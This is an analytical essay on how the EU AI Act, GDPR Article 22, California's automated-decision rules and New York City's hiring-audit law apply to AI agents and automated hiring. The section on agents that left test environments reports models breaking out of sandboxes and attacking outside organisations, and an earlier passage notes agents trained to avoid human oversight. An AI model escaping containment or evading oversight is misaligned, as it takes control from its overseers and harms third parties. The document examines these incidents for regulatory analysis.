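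A small hotel might buy an office agent whose provider has excluded recruitment in all its materials. The manager then connects the agent to the hotel's inbox and tells it to pick the five best applicants for a receptionist's job. That one typed instruction may be enough to change the agent's intended purpose, which would arguably make the hotel the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that legislators designed mainly for software companies.

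The ban on using the agent for recruitment helps the seller here. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to assist the new one with information and technical access, but not if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The hotel would then have to document the product without being able to see how it works.

If the seller never excluded recruitment, however, the agent was high-risk from the start on the Commission's reading. The hotel has not changed its purpose, so it remains a deployer, with lighter duties. Oddly, the hotel therefore has heavier duties if the seller carefully excluded recruitment than if the seller left the purpose vague. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and will need to explain in them whether an ordinary prompt can change a system's purpose.

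### The dates after the 2026 amendment

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the product route. The Commission gives the same dates. According to the recitals, the delay is due to late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

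If a provider lawfully supplied even one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date in Article 111(2), it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Agent providers often replace models and add tools, so many may soon lose this exemption, but the recital does not explain how large a change has to be to count as significant.

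The guidelines are late as well. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, points out that the Act required them by 2 February 2026. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published one.

### The Commission's answer on agents

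The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the existing definitions cover them. A typical agent contains at least one general-purpose AI model, which is a model able to perform a wide range of tasks. It is usually also an AI system because it has an interface. The rules for both general-purpose AI models and AI systems therefore apply.

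Some of those rules apply even to agents that are not classified as high-risk. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission warns that agent developers may need to build in safeguards against both. Since 2 August 2026, transparency duties have also applied to systems that interact with people or generate content. These duties matter for the hiring agent when it writes to a candidate and for the purchasing agent when it negotiates with a supplier's sales clerk.

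The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has left open the possibility of further measures. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, emphasized models, saying that agents "mainly" have elements of general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which also reported her comments.

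Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left "agent" undefined, but they object to the lack of guidance. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or changes in behaviour during use. The draft guidelines have since addressed agents made of several parts, but they cover only classification, so how providers of high-risk agents should comply remains largely unexplained.

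### Whether a high-risk agent can comply

The most serious challenge to the Commission's position is what Nannini and colleagues call behavioural drift. An agent that stores memories of past tasks may behave differently after six months even if no one has changed its code. The Act allows for planned adaptation. But under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale) and it affects compliance. A provider therefore has to know which kind of change has taken place.

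Suppose the hiring agent keeps notes on the candidates recruiters liked and uses them in later searches. After some months, it contacts far fewer people over fifty. Only a provider with complete records could trace the change to the notes, correct them and show that the system was still the one it had assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

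They also identify difficulties that do not depend on drift. Human oversight may fail if training by trial and error has rewarded an agent for avoiding it. For cybersecurity, they argue that developers should limit an agent's access through controls outside the language model, so that a manipulated model cannot exceed those limits. It can be hard to keep people informed when an agent's actions pass through several companies' software.

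This conclusion is compatible with the Commission's answer, since the Commission addresses whether the Act covers agents, while Nannini and colleagues ask whether agents can meet its requirements. If both are right, nobody could lawfully put a new hiring agent with untraceable drift on the EU market from December 2027. That would amount to a ban, though legislators never debated it as one and the Commission's answer does not mention the possibility.

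The argument depends on the words "untraceable" and "currently", though, so it is narrower than it may sound. A provider can freeze the model, clear or version the agent's memory and record every tool call. These measures may make the agent less useful, but the Act does not oblige a provider to sell a system that adapts. The evidence is also partly indirect, because most of the technical standards were still confidential drafts and Nannini and colleagues inferred from the Act's requirements what any standard would have to contain. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues cite the Future Society, a policy organisation, which predicts that the standards will probably not deal fully with the risks of agents.

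On balance, they make a strong case against one type of agent but a much weaker one against high-risk agents in general. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of what an agent does, which data and systems it reaches, and whom it affects.

### Regulating the model inside the agent

When a company sells an agent built on another company's model, EU rules make the seller responsible for the AI system and the model's developer responsible for the model. Developers have the heaviest duties when their models have "systemic risk". According to Nannini and colleagues, a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it.

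Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, and the European Commission states that under point (e) a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A model below the computing threshold could therefore face the extra duties because it works well as an agent. The criterion concerns the model's capabilities, so it applies in the same way even if an owner makes one particular agent ask permission before every step.

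Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the models' risks, taking into account their autonomous capabilities and use in agents. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that these risks include potential loss of control. The duties apply regardless of what customers use the model for, so they cover some of what Annex III leaves out. If the operations agent runs on such a model, the developer must consider the risk that the agent will exceed its instructions. The company that gave the agent administrator access to its cloud has no corresponding duty under these rules.

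The AI Office enforces the rules on models and has had full powers to do so since 2 August 2026. It can obtain access to a model, evaluate it, and have it restricted or recalled. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With some exceptions, the amending regulation also makes the office the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. The office would therefore supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise a start-up's agent built on that model.

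### Agents that left their test environments

Classifying an agent by its intended purpose is of little use when it does something nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Soares reports, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Annex III has no entry for such incidents, so the Commission has turned to the rules on models.

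The AI Office reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes requests to leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

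On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to that report, as relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and a fine could reach 3 percent of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

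The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market or into use, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

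The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial, outside a laboratory or simulation, that tests a system for its intended purpose and gathers data. The escaped models affected real organisations, but an accidental break-in does not fit this definition well. The exemption would also be much harder to use for a model that was already on sale when it escaped.

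The Commission makes a broader argument, telling Soares that the duties on a systemic-risk model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations similarly say the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code. The Act could have required that report only if some duties already apply during testing.

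The Commission's view has a good practical basis, because a developer that began assessing a model's dangers only on the day of release would be too late to prevent many of them. But the wording of Article 2(8) makes that view harder to defend, since it refers to AI models as well as AI systems and makes no exception for models with systemic risk. If the Commission fines either company for conduct during testing, the Court of Justice may have to decide which reading is correct.

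## Decisions without a human: EU data protection law and California's privacy rules

Under the AI Act, a scoring tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision. The recruiter's role matters much more under two privacy regimes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to decisions that software makes alone. California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to software that replaces a human decision-maker. This is the narrowest test for decision systems; Colorado's law, for example, has a lower threshold.

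### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples.

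These conditions apply regardless of how a system makes its decisions. The scripted office bot described earlier is outside the AI Act because people wrote all its rules. Article 22 could still apply when the bot suspends an individual customer's overdue account, if the customer loses something important, such as a phone line.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The person does not have to object first, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who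 is making the (automated) decisions?* notes.

The timing of human involvement therefore matters. A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a person takes a real part before it is made. If a person looks at the case only after a complaint, that review is a safeguard, but the decision is still automated.

### A credit score as a decision

The leading case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), arose after a bank refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ. The bank had received a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to TLT, SCHUFA argued that it had made no automated decision because the bank was ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting her application. An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in December 2023.

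According to Verfassungsblog, it was undisputed that Article 22 covers decisions to grant or refuse credit and that SCHUFA's software produces the scores automatically. It was less clear whether a score that one company sends to another is itself a decision. The CJEU held that it is, if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's statement that an insufficient score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases.

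The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain its logic, and the bank would generally have no explanation to give her.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the involvement of bank staff made no difference, because they followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. This is consistent with the word "solely" because the CJEU treated the production of the score as the decision, and SCHUFA's software did that without human involvement. The bank staff's behaviour mattered because it showed how much depended on the score.

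The judgment does not define "strongly". The phrase "almost all cases" describes the lending practice in the case before the CJEU and does not set a minimum. So a bank that overrides one in five poor scores cannot tell from the ruling whether the score still counts as a decision.

### Chains of systems

Before this ruling, a company that supplied scores could say that its customers made the decisions. Bristows observes that the CJEU extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score or probability value. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Lölfing and Boardman make the wider point that Article 22 can cover a step that only prepares for someone else's decision.

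Suppose an employer buys reliability ratings from another company for its hiring agent to use. The agent reads each candidate's rating, work history and answers, then rejects some candidates without asking a recruiter. Each rejection is probably an automated decision by the employer. If a low rating nearly always leads to rejection, the rating is probably also an automated decision by the company that produced it. Each company then needs its own exception from the prohibition.

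The ratings company's legal duties depend on what its customers do. An employer could turn the rating from a minor input into a decision by changing one line of the agent's instructions from "consider the rating" to "reject anyone rated below 40". The ratings company might never find out. It could limit such uses by contract and ask customers for figures on how often low ratings end in rejection.

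Those figures would be useful even though it is hard to tell how much weight a language model gives to one piece of text. The employer can compare the agent's rejections of low-rated and high-rated candidates without looking inside the model. The comparison is imperfect, since people with low ratings may also have weaker applications. Running the same applications again with the ratings removed would be a better check.

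It is less certain whether the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision. The CJEU considered a score passed to a third party, and its concern about the missing explanation is weaker when the employer has all the information. Still, it would be odd if an employer could escape Article 22 by moving the scoring tool in-house. Article 22 covers an employer that automatically rejects every applicant with 70 points or fewer, regardless of the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling might extend the article to an employer whose recruiter looks at each low score but almost never disagrees with it.

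### The digital omnibus has not changed Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR among other laws. Article 22 of the GDPR currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the package would reword it to describe when such decisions are allowed. The Commission also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use by stating that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

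EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and feared that human intervention would become a formality. In a joint opinion, the EDPB, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, asked for clearer changes to Article 22 (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

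Member states largely sided with the authorities on the prohibition. An April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its limited exemptions but keeps the Commission's change to the contract exception. A May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. The next draft changed neither the recital nor the amendment to Article 22, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

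None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that talks can start once the European Parliament has a position too. That should happen in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the amendments take effect, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

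The contract change would make automated screening easier for the hiring agent's owner to justify, though the screening would still be an automated decision. An employer with 3,000 applications for one job may want to claim that automated screening is necessary before it can offer anyone a contract. At present, an applicant can reply that people could have read the applications. Under the Council's drafts, that reply would no longer be enough by itself.

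### California's three conditions for human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued California's rules, which apply to businesses. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes a definition of ADMT that covers any computing technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making.

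"Substantially" suggests a matter of degree, but the rules define the phrase much more strictly. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a human to be involved, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
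- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer has to meet all three conditions to count as involved. A junior employee who understands a score and studies the whole file but cannot overrule the score does not qualify, nor does a director who has full authority but reads only the score.

The duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", which means one that provides or denies any of the following:

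- financial or lending services;
- housing;
- education enrolment or opportunities;
- employment or independent contracting opportunities, or compensation; or
- healthcare services.

The scoring tool and the hiring agent can affect decisions on this list. The purchasing, operations and trading agents normally do not, whether or not a person supervises them.

California allows automated decisions, but a business must tell people about the technology before using it on them. According to the National Law Review, people can also opt out in certain contexts and get details of how the business used automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision about them. A lender that refuses loans automatically therefore needs a legal exception in the EU, while in California it needs notices and a way to handle requests.

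An earlier CPPA draft of the definition also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making, which could have included a score that a recruiter considers among other things. Business groups objected to the draft rules. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the rules exceeded the agency's powers and intruded on work by the legislature and the governor. The final version of the definition no longer includes the "substantially facilitate" wording.

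Some commenters on the revised text still thought the definition was too broad. Others worried that removing its references to AI might let a company claim that its system was AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA rejected both objections and replied to the second that the definition covers any technology that meets its terms, whether or not it uses AI.

The final rules address New York's spreadsheet problem. According to another article in the National Law Review, they exclude web hosting, data storage and similar services, as well as spreadsheets and calculators, unless a business uses them to replace human decisions. A formula like Idaho's would therefore not be exempt just because it was in Excel, although California's rules would not apply to a state benefits agency.

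### Forty steps and one approval

Both laws are fairly easy to apply when one score leads to one decision, but harder to apply to an agent that takes many steps. Suppose an employer asks the hiring agent to find candidates for a warehouse supervisor job, and a recruiter has to approve the interview invitations before they go out.

| Steps | What happens | People who drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The agent searches professional profiles and finds 300 people | None |
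| 7 | It discards those who seem to have too little experience | 180 |
| 8–20 | It writes to the other 120, and 45 reply | 75 |
| 21–34 | It questions the 45 and summarises their answers | None |
| 35 | It picks the best eight | 37 |
| 36–39 | It finds free times and drafts invitations | None |
| 40 | It sends the invitations after the recruiter approves them | None |

The recruiter sees eight names, a short summary of each person and a button marked "approve". The employer might say that the only decision is the one a human makes at step 40. That reasonably describes what happened to those eight people, but not what happened to the other applicants, whose names the recruiter did not see.

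Most of the forty steps cannot be decisions under either law because they have no significant effect on anyone. The agent chooses to check a calendar without a human, and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act might call that a decision, but Article 22 of the GDPR requires much more serious consequences. The steps that matter are 7 and 35, where the agent excludes people, unlike the 75 who dropped out by not replying.

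Step 35 is the clearer case. The 37 people had answered questions about a job and lost the chance of an interview without a human looking at their answers. This closely resembles the GDPR's example of online recruitment. In California, it is arguably a denial of an employment opportunity. The recruiter's approval at step 40 doesn't help the employer, because she approved invitations to other people.

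It is less clear whether the rules cover the 180 people discarded at step 7, who never applied and probably don't know that the job exists. Losing an opportunity nobody offered them may not be significant enough for Article 22, and it is debatable whether a business "denies" a job to someone it never contacted. But if many employers use similar agents, a person whose profile lacks the expected words might stop hearing from recruiters altogether, which would be a serious effect even though each agent's step would look minor on its own.

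An agent might also exclude people without explicitly rejecting them. It could contact candidates in order, starting with the most promising, and stop once it had filled eight interview slots. The people further down the list would never receive a rejection, and the log would not record one. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include a number of different acts, so a court could treat the ordering of the list as the decision, much as the CJEU treated the score. But no ruling has yet applied that reasoning to a sequence of an agent's actions.

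### Whether the recruiter saw enough

California's conditions give a fairly precise way to examine the recruiter's role for the eight people on the screen. She may know how to read the summaries, but she also needs to know what they leave out. She has the authority to refuse an invitation. The second condition is the difficult one, because the candidates' answers are surely relevant and she has seen only the agent's version of them. She is probably involved if she opens the full answers, but probably not if she merely has access to them, since the condition requires her to review the information.

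For the 37, she meets none of the conditions unless the employer redesigns the process to show her all 45 candidates with their answers and let her restore anyone the agent had dropped. At four minutes per candidate, the review would take three hours. Reading the original 300 profiles at the same speed would take 20 hours. The employer bought the agent to avoid that work, so real involvement would take up much of the time it hoped to save.

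EU law can give a different answer from California's rules on the same facts. California's conditions concern what reviewers know, do and have power to change, whereas the main test under the SCHUFA ruling is how far the outcome follows the machine's output. A conscientious recruiter might read everything and still agree with the agent 98 times out of 100 because the agent is good at the task. She would count as involved under California's rules, but an EU court might find that she draws strongly on the agent's output. A careless recruiter who rejects a fifth of the agent's suggestions on a whim would fail California's second condition, but the lower rate of agreement would make it harder to show under EU law that the agent's list was decisive.

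### Does approval change the result?

Both laws assume that a person's involvement can change the result. Automation bias, the deference to faulty software that Richardson describes, is a reason to doubt this. The recruiter at step 40 is badly placed to resist it because she sees a finished list, written in confident prose, and any evidence of a mistake is in the 39 steps she did not watch.

The lending practice in the SCHUFA case is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that bank staff deferred to the scores. If a score predicts defaults well, careful staff will usually agree with it. How often they agree is informative only when combined with how often the score is wrong. Suppose software rejects 100 applicants, ten of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses three of the rejections. She has corrected at most three of the ten mistakes, and fewer if some of her reversals were wrong. An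 employer could measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by putting a few known errors into each batch and counting how many they find. Neither Article 22 nor California's definition requires such a check.

### The case for and against the narrow test

A test based on the absence of a human has three advantages. It excludes software that looks up a fact, tidies a file or suggests an interview question, so businesses don't have to send notices about every minor tool. It focuses the law on people who have had no chance to put their case to anyone. It also gives businesses a practical reason to keep a competent employee in charge, because doing so removes the duties. CalChamber's members had good reason to prefer this test to a rule covering anything that "facilitates" a decision, which could have included much of the software in an ordinary personnel department.

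The same incentive can also encourage businesses to add human review in name only. The National Law Review tells businesses that they can use these technologies without triggering the definition, and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities", if there is enough human involvement. The advice is accurate, but the cheapest way to follow it is to add an approval button and have an employee press it. People affected would then lose their notice, their right to opt out and their access to an explanation, and might gain nothing in return if the employee approves everything. Financial rules on algorithmic trading partly avoid this problem, because an order can still fall under them after a person approves it.

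California's three conditions are a serious attempt to rule out nominal reviewers, and they are much more specific than the GDPR's word "solely". In practice, their weakness is that a business decides for itself whether its reviewers meet them, and it sends no notice if it decides they do. The 37 rejected candidates would then have little reason to suspect that software had rejected them, and a regulator would need the agent's log and the recruiter's screen history to find out.

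## The weight of a score: New York City's hiring law

California's privacy rules on automated decisions stop applying once a competent reviewer takes a real part in the decision. New York City's hiring law can still apply then, because it depends on how much the software's output counts compared with everything else. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. The city's task force on automated systems had failed to agree on a general definition in 2019. Two years later, the City Council wrote one for hiring and promotion only, and the city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

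Before an employer uses an AEDT to screen anyone, an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must have published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

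For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selected by the share for the group with the highest share. The result is the "impact ratio". In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the ratio for women is 0.979. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. In a letter on the draft rules, the AI governance company Credo AI objected that employers usually choose from the highest scorers, where a tool that looks fair at the median may not be. The letter is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023).

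The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result may keep using the tool. The ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

### The parts of the definition

The statute defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. A tool meets the definition only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making about whom to hire or promote.

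Almost any software is a computational process, so the law's first real limit is the technique the software uses. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined the covered techniques in rules it adopted in 2023. To be covered, the software must produce a prediction or a classification. A computer must also have chosen, at least in part, which inputs to use and how much weight to give them, to improve accuracy. The scoring tool meets this second condition if its developers trained it on records of past hires. A filter for which a recruiter picked the keywords and the points does not, even if it rejects just as many people.

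An earlier draft was even narrower because it also required developers to refine the model with training and testing data or a similar method. Credo AI warned that this would exclude a program that scores applicants by matching words in their résumés to the job description. The department dropped the requirement, but the recruiter's keyword filter is still outside the definition because no computer chose its inputs or weights.

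The statute excludes spreadsheets, calculators and databases, but only if they neither support discretionary decisions nor materially affect people. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants should therefore not be excluded just because it is a spreadsheet. If a person wrote the ranking formula, though, the rule on technique excludes it anyway.

An "employment decision" includes screening at any stage. In the rules' example, a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews needs an audit even though the employer does not use it for the final choice.

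### Three ways to assist "substantially"

The Council did not define "substantially assist or replace", but the department's rules limit it to three cases. The department's slides for a meeting with auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), include an example of each.

- The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else. For example, résumé software alone determines who gets an interview.
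- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion. People and software both score the applicants, and the software's scores count for more.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment. People pick ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

The second case depends on relative weight, which produces some strange results. Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, asked the department about a score that counts for 20 percent of a decision alongside eight other factors worth 10 percent each. On the wording of the rule, the law covers that score, because no other factor counts for as much, but not a score worth 49 percent if the interview is worth 51.

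An employer can also change whether the law covers its tool by regrouping its criteria, without changing any applicant's chances. Suppose the tool's score is worth 30 percent, the interview 40 and references 30. The law does not cover the tool. If the employer splits the interview into communication and motivation, at 20 percent each, and splits references into two criteria at 15 percent each, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the employer needs an audit.

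Most employers have no such percentages to examine. Credo AI told the department that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a person's decision. A recruiter who says she "looks at everything" may be honest and still not know which factor usually decides the outcome.

The first draft, from September 2022, defined the third case more broadly, covering outputs that "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The department deleted "or modify" three months later and never restored it. The deletion matters when a recruiter ranks an applicant third, sees a low score and moves him down to ninth, just below the cut-off for interviews. The score modified her conclusion, but it is harder to say that it overruled her, because she made the change herself.

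### Who wanted a narrower or wider rule

The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to delete the second and third cases, which would have left only sole reliance. It also wanted an exemption for automated searches of résumés for skills or experience. It argued that employers were short of workers and that the rules would reduce the number of candidates they could consider. ADP, which sells payroll and hiring software, had praised the first draft for limiting the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision and excluding "supplemental uses".

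Several other commenters thought the three cases would exempt nearly everyone. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every tool as one part of a holistic review. The firm wanted the department to restore the words "or modify" and to drop the requirement that the output outweigh every other criterion. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, proposed covering any output that is "an important or significant factor".

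BABL AI, an algorithm auditor, explained how easily a vendor could design around the rule. Hiring software usually displays a candidate's profile and other information on the same screen as the score, or one click away. The employer can then say that the score was neither the only factor nor the main one, and that it was not used to overrule anyone.

BABL AI would gain business from a wider definition, and the Chamber's members would save money under a narrower one. But Data & Society, which does not sell audits, reached much the same conclusion. It suspected that very few employers had a system that would fall under a reasonable interpretation of the rule, because people almost always make the final choice.

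That prediction seems too pessimistic on one point. In June 2023 guidance, New York City confirmed that the law applies when a tool substantially helps at any point in the hiring process, so the employer has to consider the tool's weight at the stage where it is used. A tool that alone cuts 900 applications to 50 is covered, even if people then choose carefully among the 50.

The critics have a better case when the tool only ranks the 900 applicants. A recruiter who reads from the top and stops when she has enough good candidates lets the ranking determine whose applications go unread. Her employer can still argue that she was free to keep reading, and that she judged the applications she did read on other grounds. The rules mention rankings as a form of output but do not address this use of them.

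### Software that issues no score

The rules define "simplified output" as a prediction or classification, which may take the form of a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking. Software that only translates or transcribes existing text does not count. The hiring agent produces several outputs that fit this definition to different degrees, though none of them is a score.

| What the agent produces | Is it "simplified output"? |
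|---|---|
| A transcript of a candidate's answers | No, because the rules exclude transcription |
| A time for an interview | No, if someone has already chosen the candidate |
| A follow-up question | Probably not, although the choice of question may reflect an assessment |
| A written summary of the answers | Arguable: "a weak communicator" assigns a trait to the candidate, which the rules treat as a classification, but a neutral summary may not |
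| Interview invitations to some candidates only | Arguable, but probably yes |

The last row matters most. An employer could argue that the statute describes a process that "issues" an output for someone to use, but the agent issues an email, and nobody at the company sees or uses a score.

The opposite argument, that selection counts as simplified output, is stronger. To invite eight people out of 45, the agent has to divide them into two groups, and the rules define classification as assigning an observation to a group. The rules also cover how to audit a tool that "selects candidates" to move forward, which implies that selection without a score can be enough. An auditor needs only the number of people in each group and the number selected, both of which should be in the agent's log. The law covers tools that "replace" discretion, so it would be odd to exempt an agent because it replaced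 the recruiter so completely that no score was needed. If selection counts as simplified output, the employer is relying on it alone, which is the first of the three cases.

The employer could also argue that nobody has tuned the agent's language model to predict who would make a good warehouse supervisor, because its developers trained it to predict text. The rules require a computer to have weighted the inputs in order to improve the accuracy of "the prediction or classification". Taken literally, this argument would exempt most general-purpose AI models from a law that expressly names artificial intelligence. The department would have good reason to reject it, but the wording of the rules leaves room for it.

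A much clearer limit is that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job by submitting the necessary information in the format the employer requires. Under the department's guidance, employers do not need an audit to scan a bank of résumés, contact potential candidates or invite applications. The hiring agent does much of its work at that stage. In the earlier warehouse example, the agent discarded 180 people who had never applied, so Local Law 144 does not protect them.

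The 45 people who answered the agent's questions are a harder case. Their answers may amount to an application, but the employer sets the format for applications and could say that people haven't applied until they fill in a form after the interview. The Center for Democracy & Technology had objected that limiting the rules to "candidates" would let automated tools control which workers learn of a job. The limit was easier to apply when separate programs advertised the job and screened the replies, whereas an agent may do both in a single conversation.

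### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law does not require an employer to tell anyone that it has decided it is exempt under the definition. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection advised employers to consult experts on whether their software uses a covered technique. It also suggested that they keep records of all their electronic hiring tools, how they used them and what other methods they used. Such records would help settle a dispute about a score's weight, but the department offered this only as a "tip".

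An employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that has no hiring software or one that is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) takes its title from its term for cases where the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

The researchers asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

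These figures do not show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. Some may have used no AEDT, and others may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. Reports could also be hard to find because the city has no central register. Fleischer-Black, a reporter for a legal publication, found five companies' results in the weeks after enforcement began (*NYC AI Audit Law*), while Wright and colleagues had collected reports from 14 employers within a month.

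Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside those companies can check whether they were right. Another employer said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which suggests that the law can change behaviour without producing an audit.

Some employers found the definition confusing or inconvenient. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. Others said they did not rely "solely" on such tools, but that does not by itself exempt them, because sole reliance is only one of the three cases in the definition. Wright and colleagues also point out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much influence each gives it. Someone who applies to both may therefore be protected by an audit at only one.

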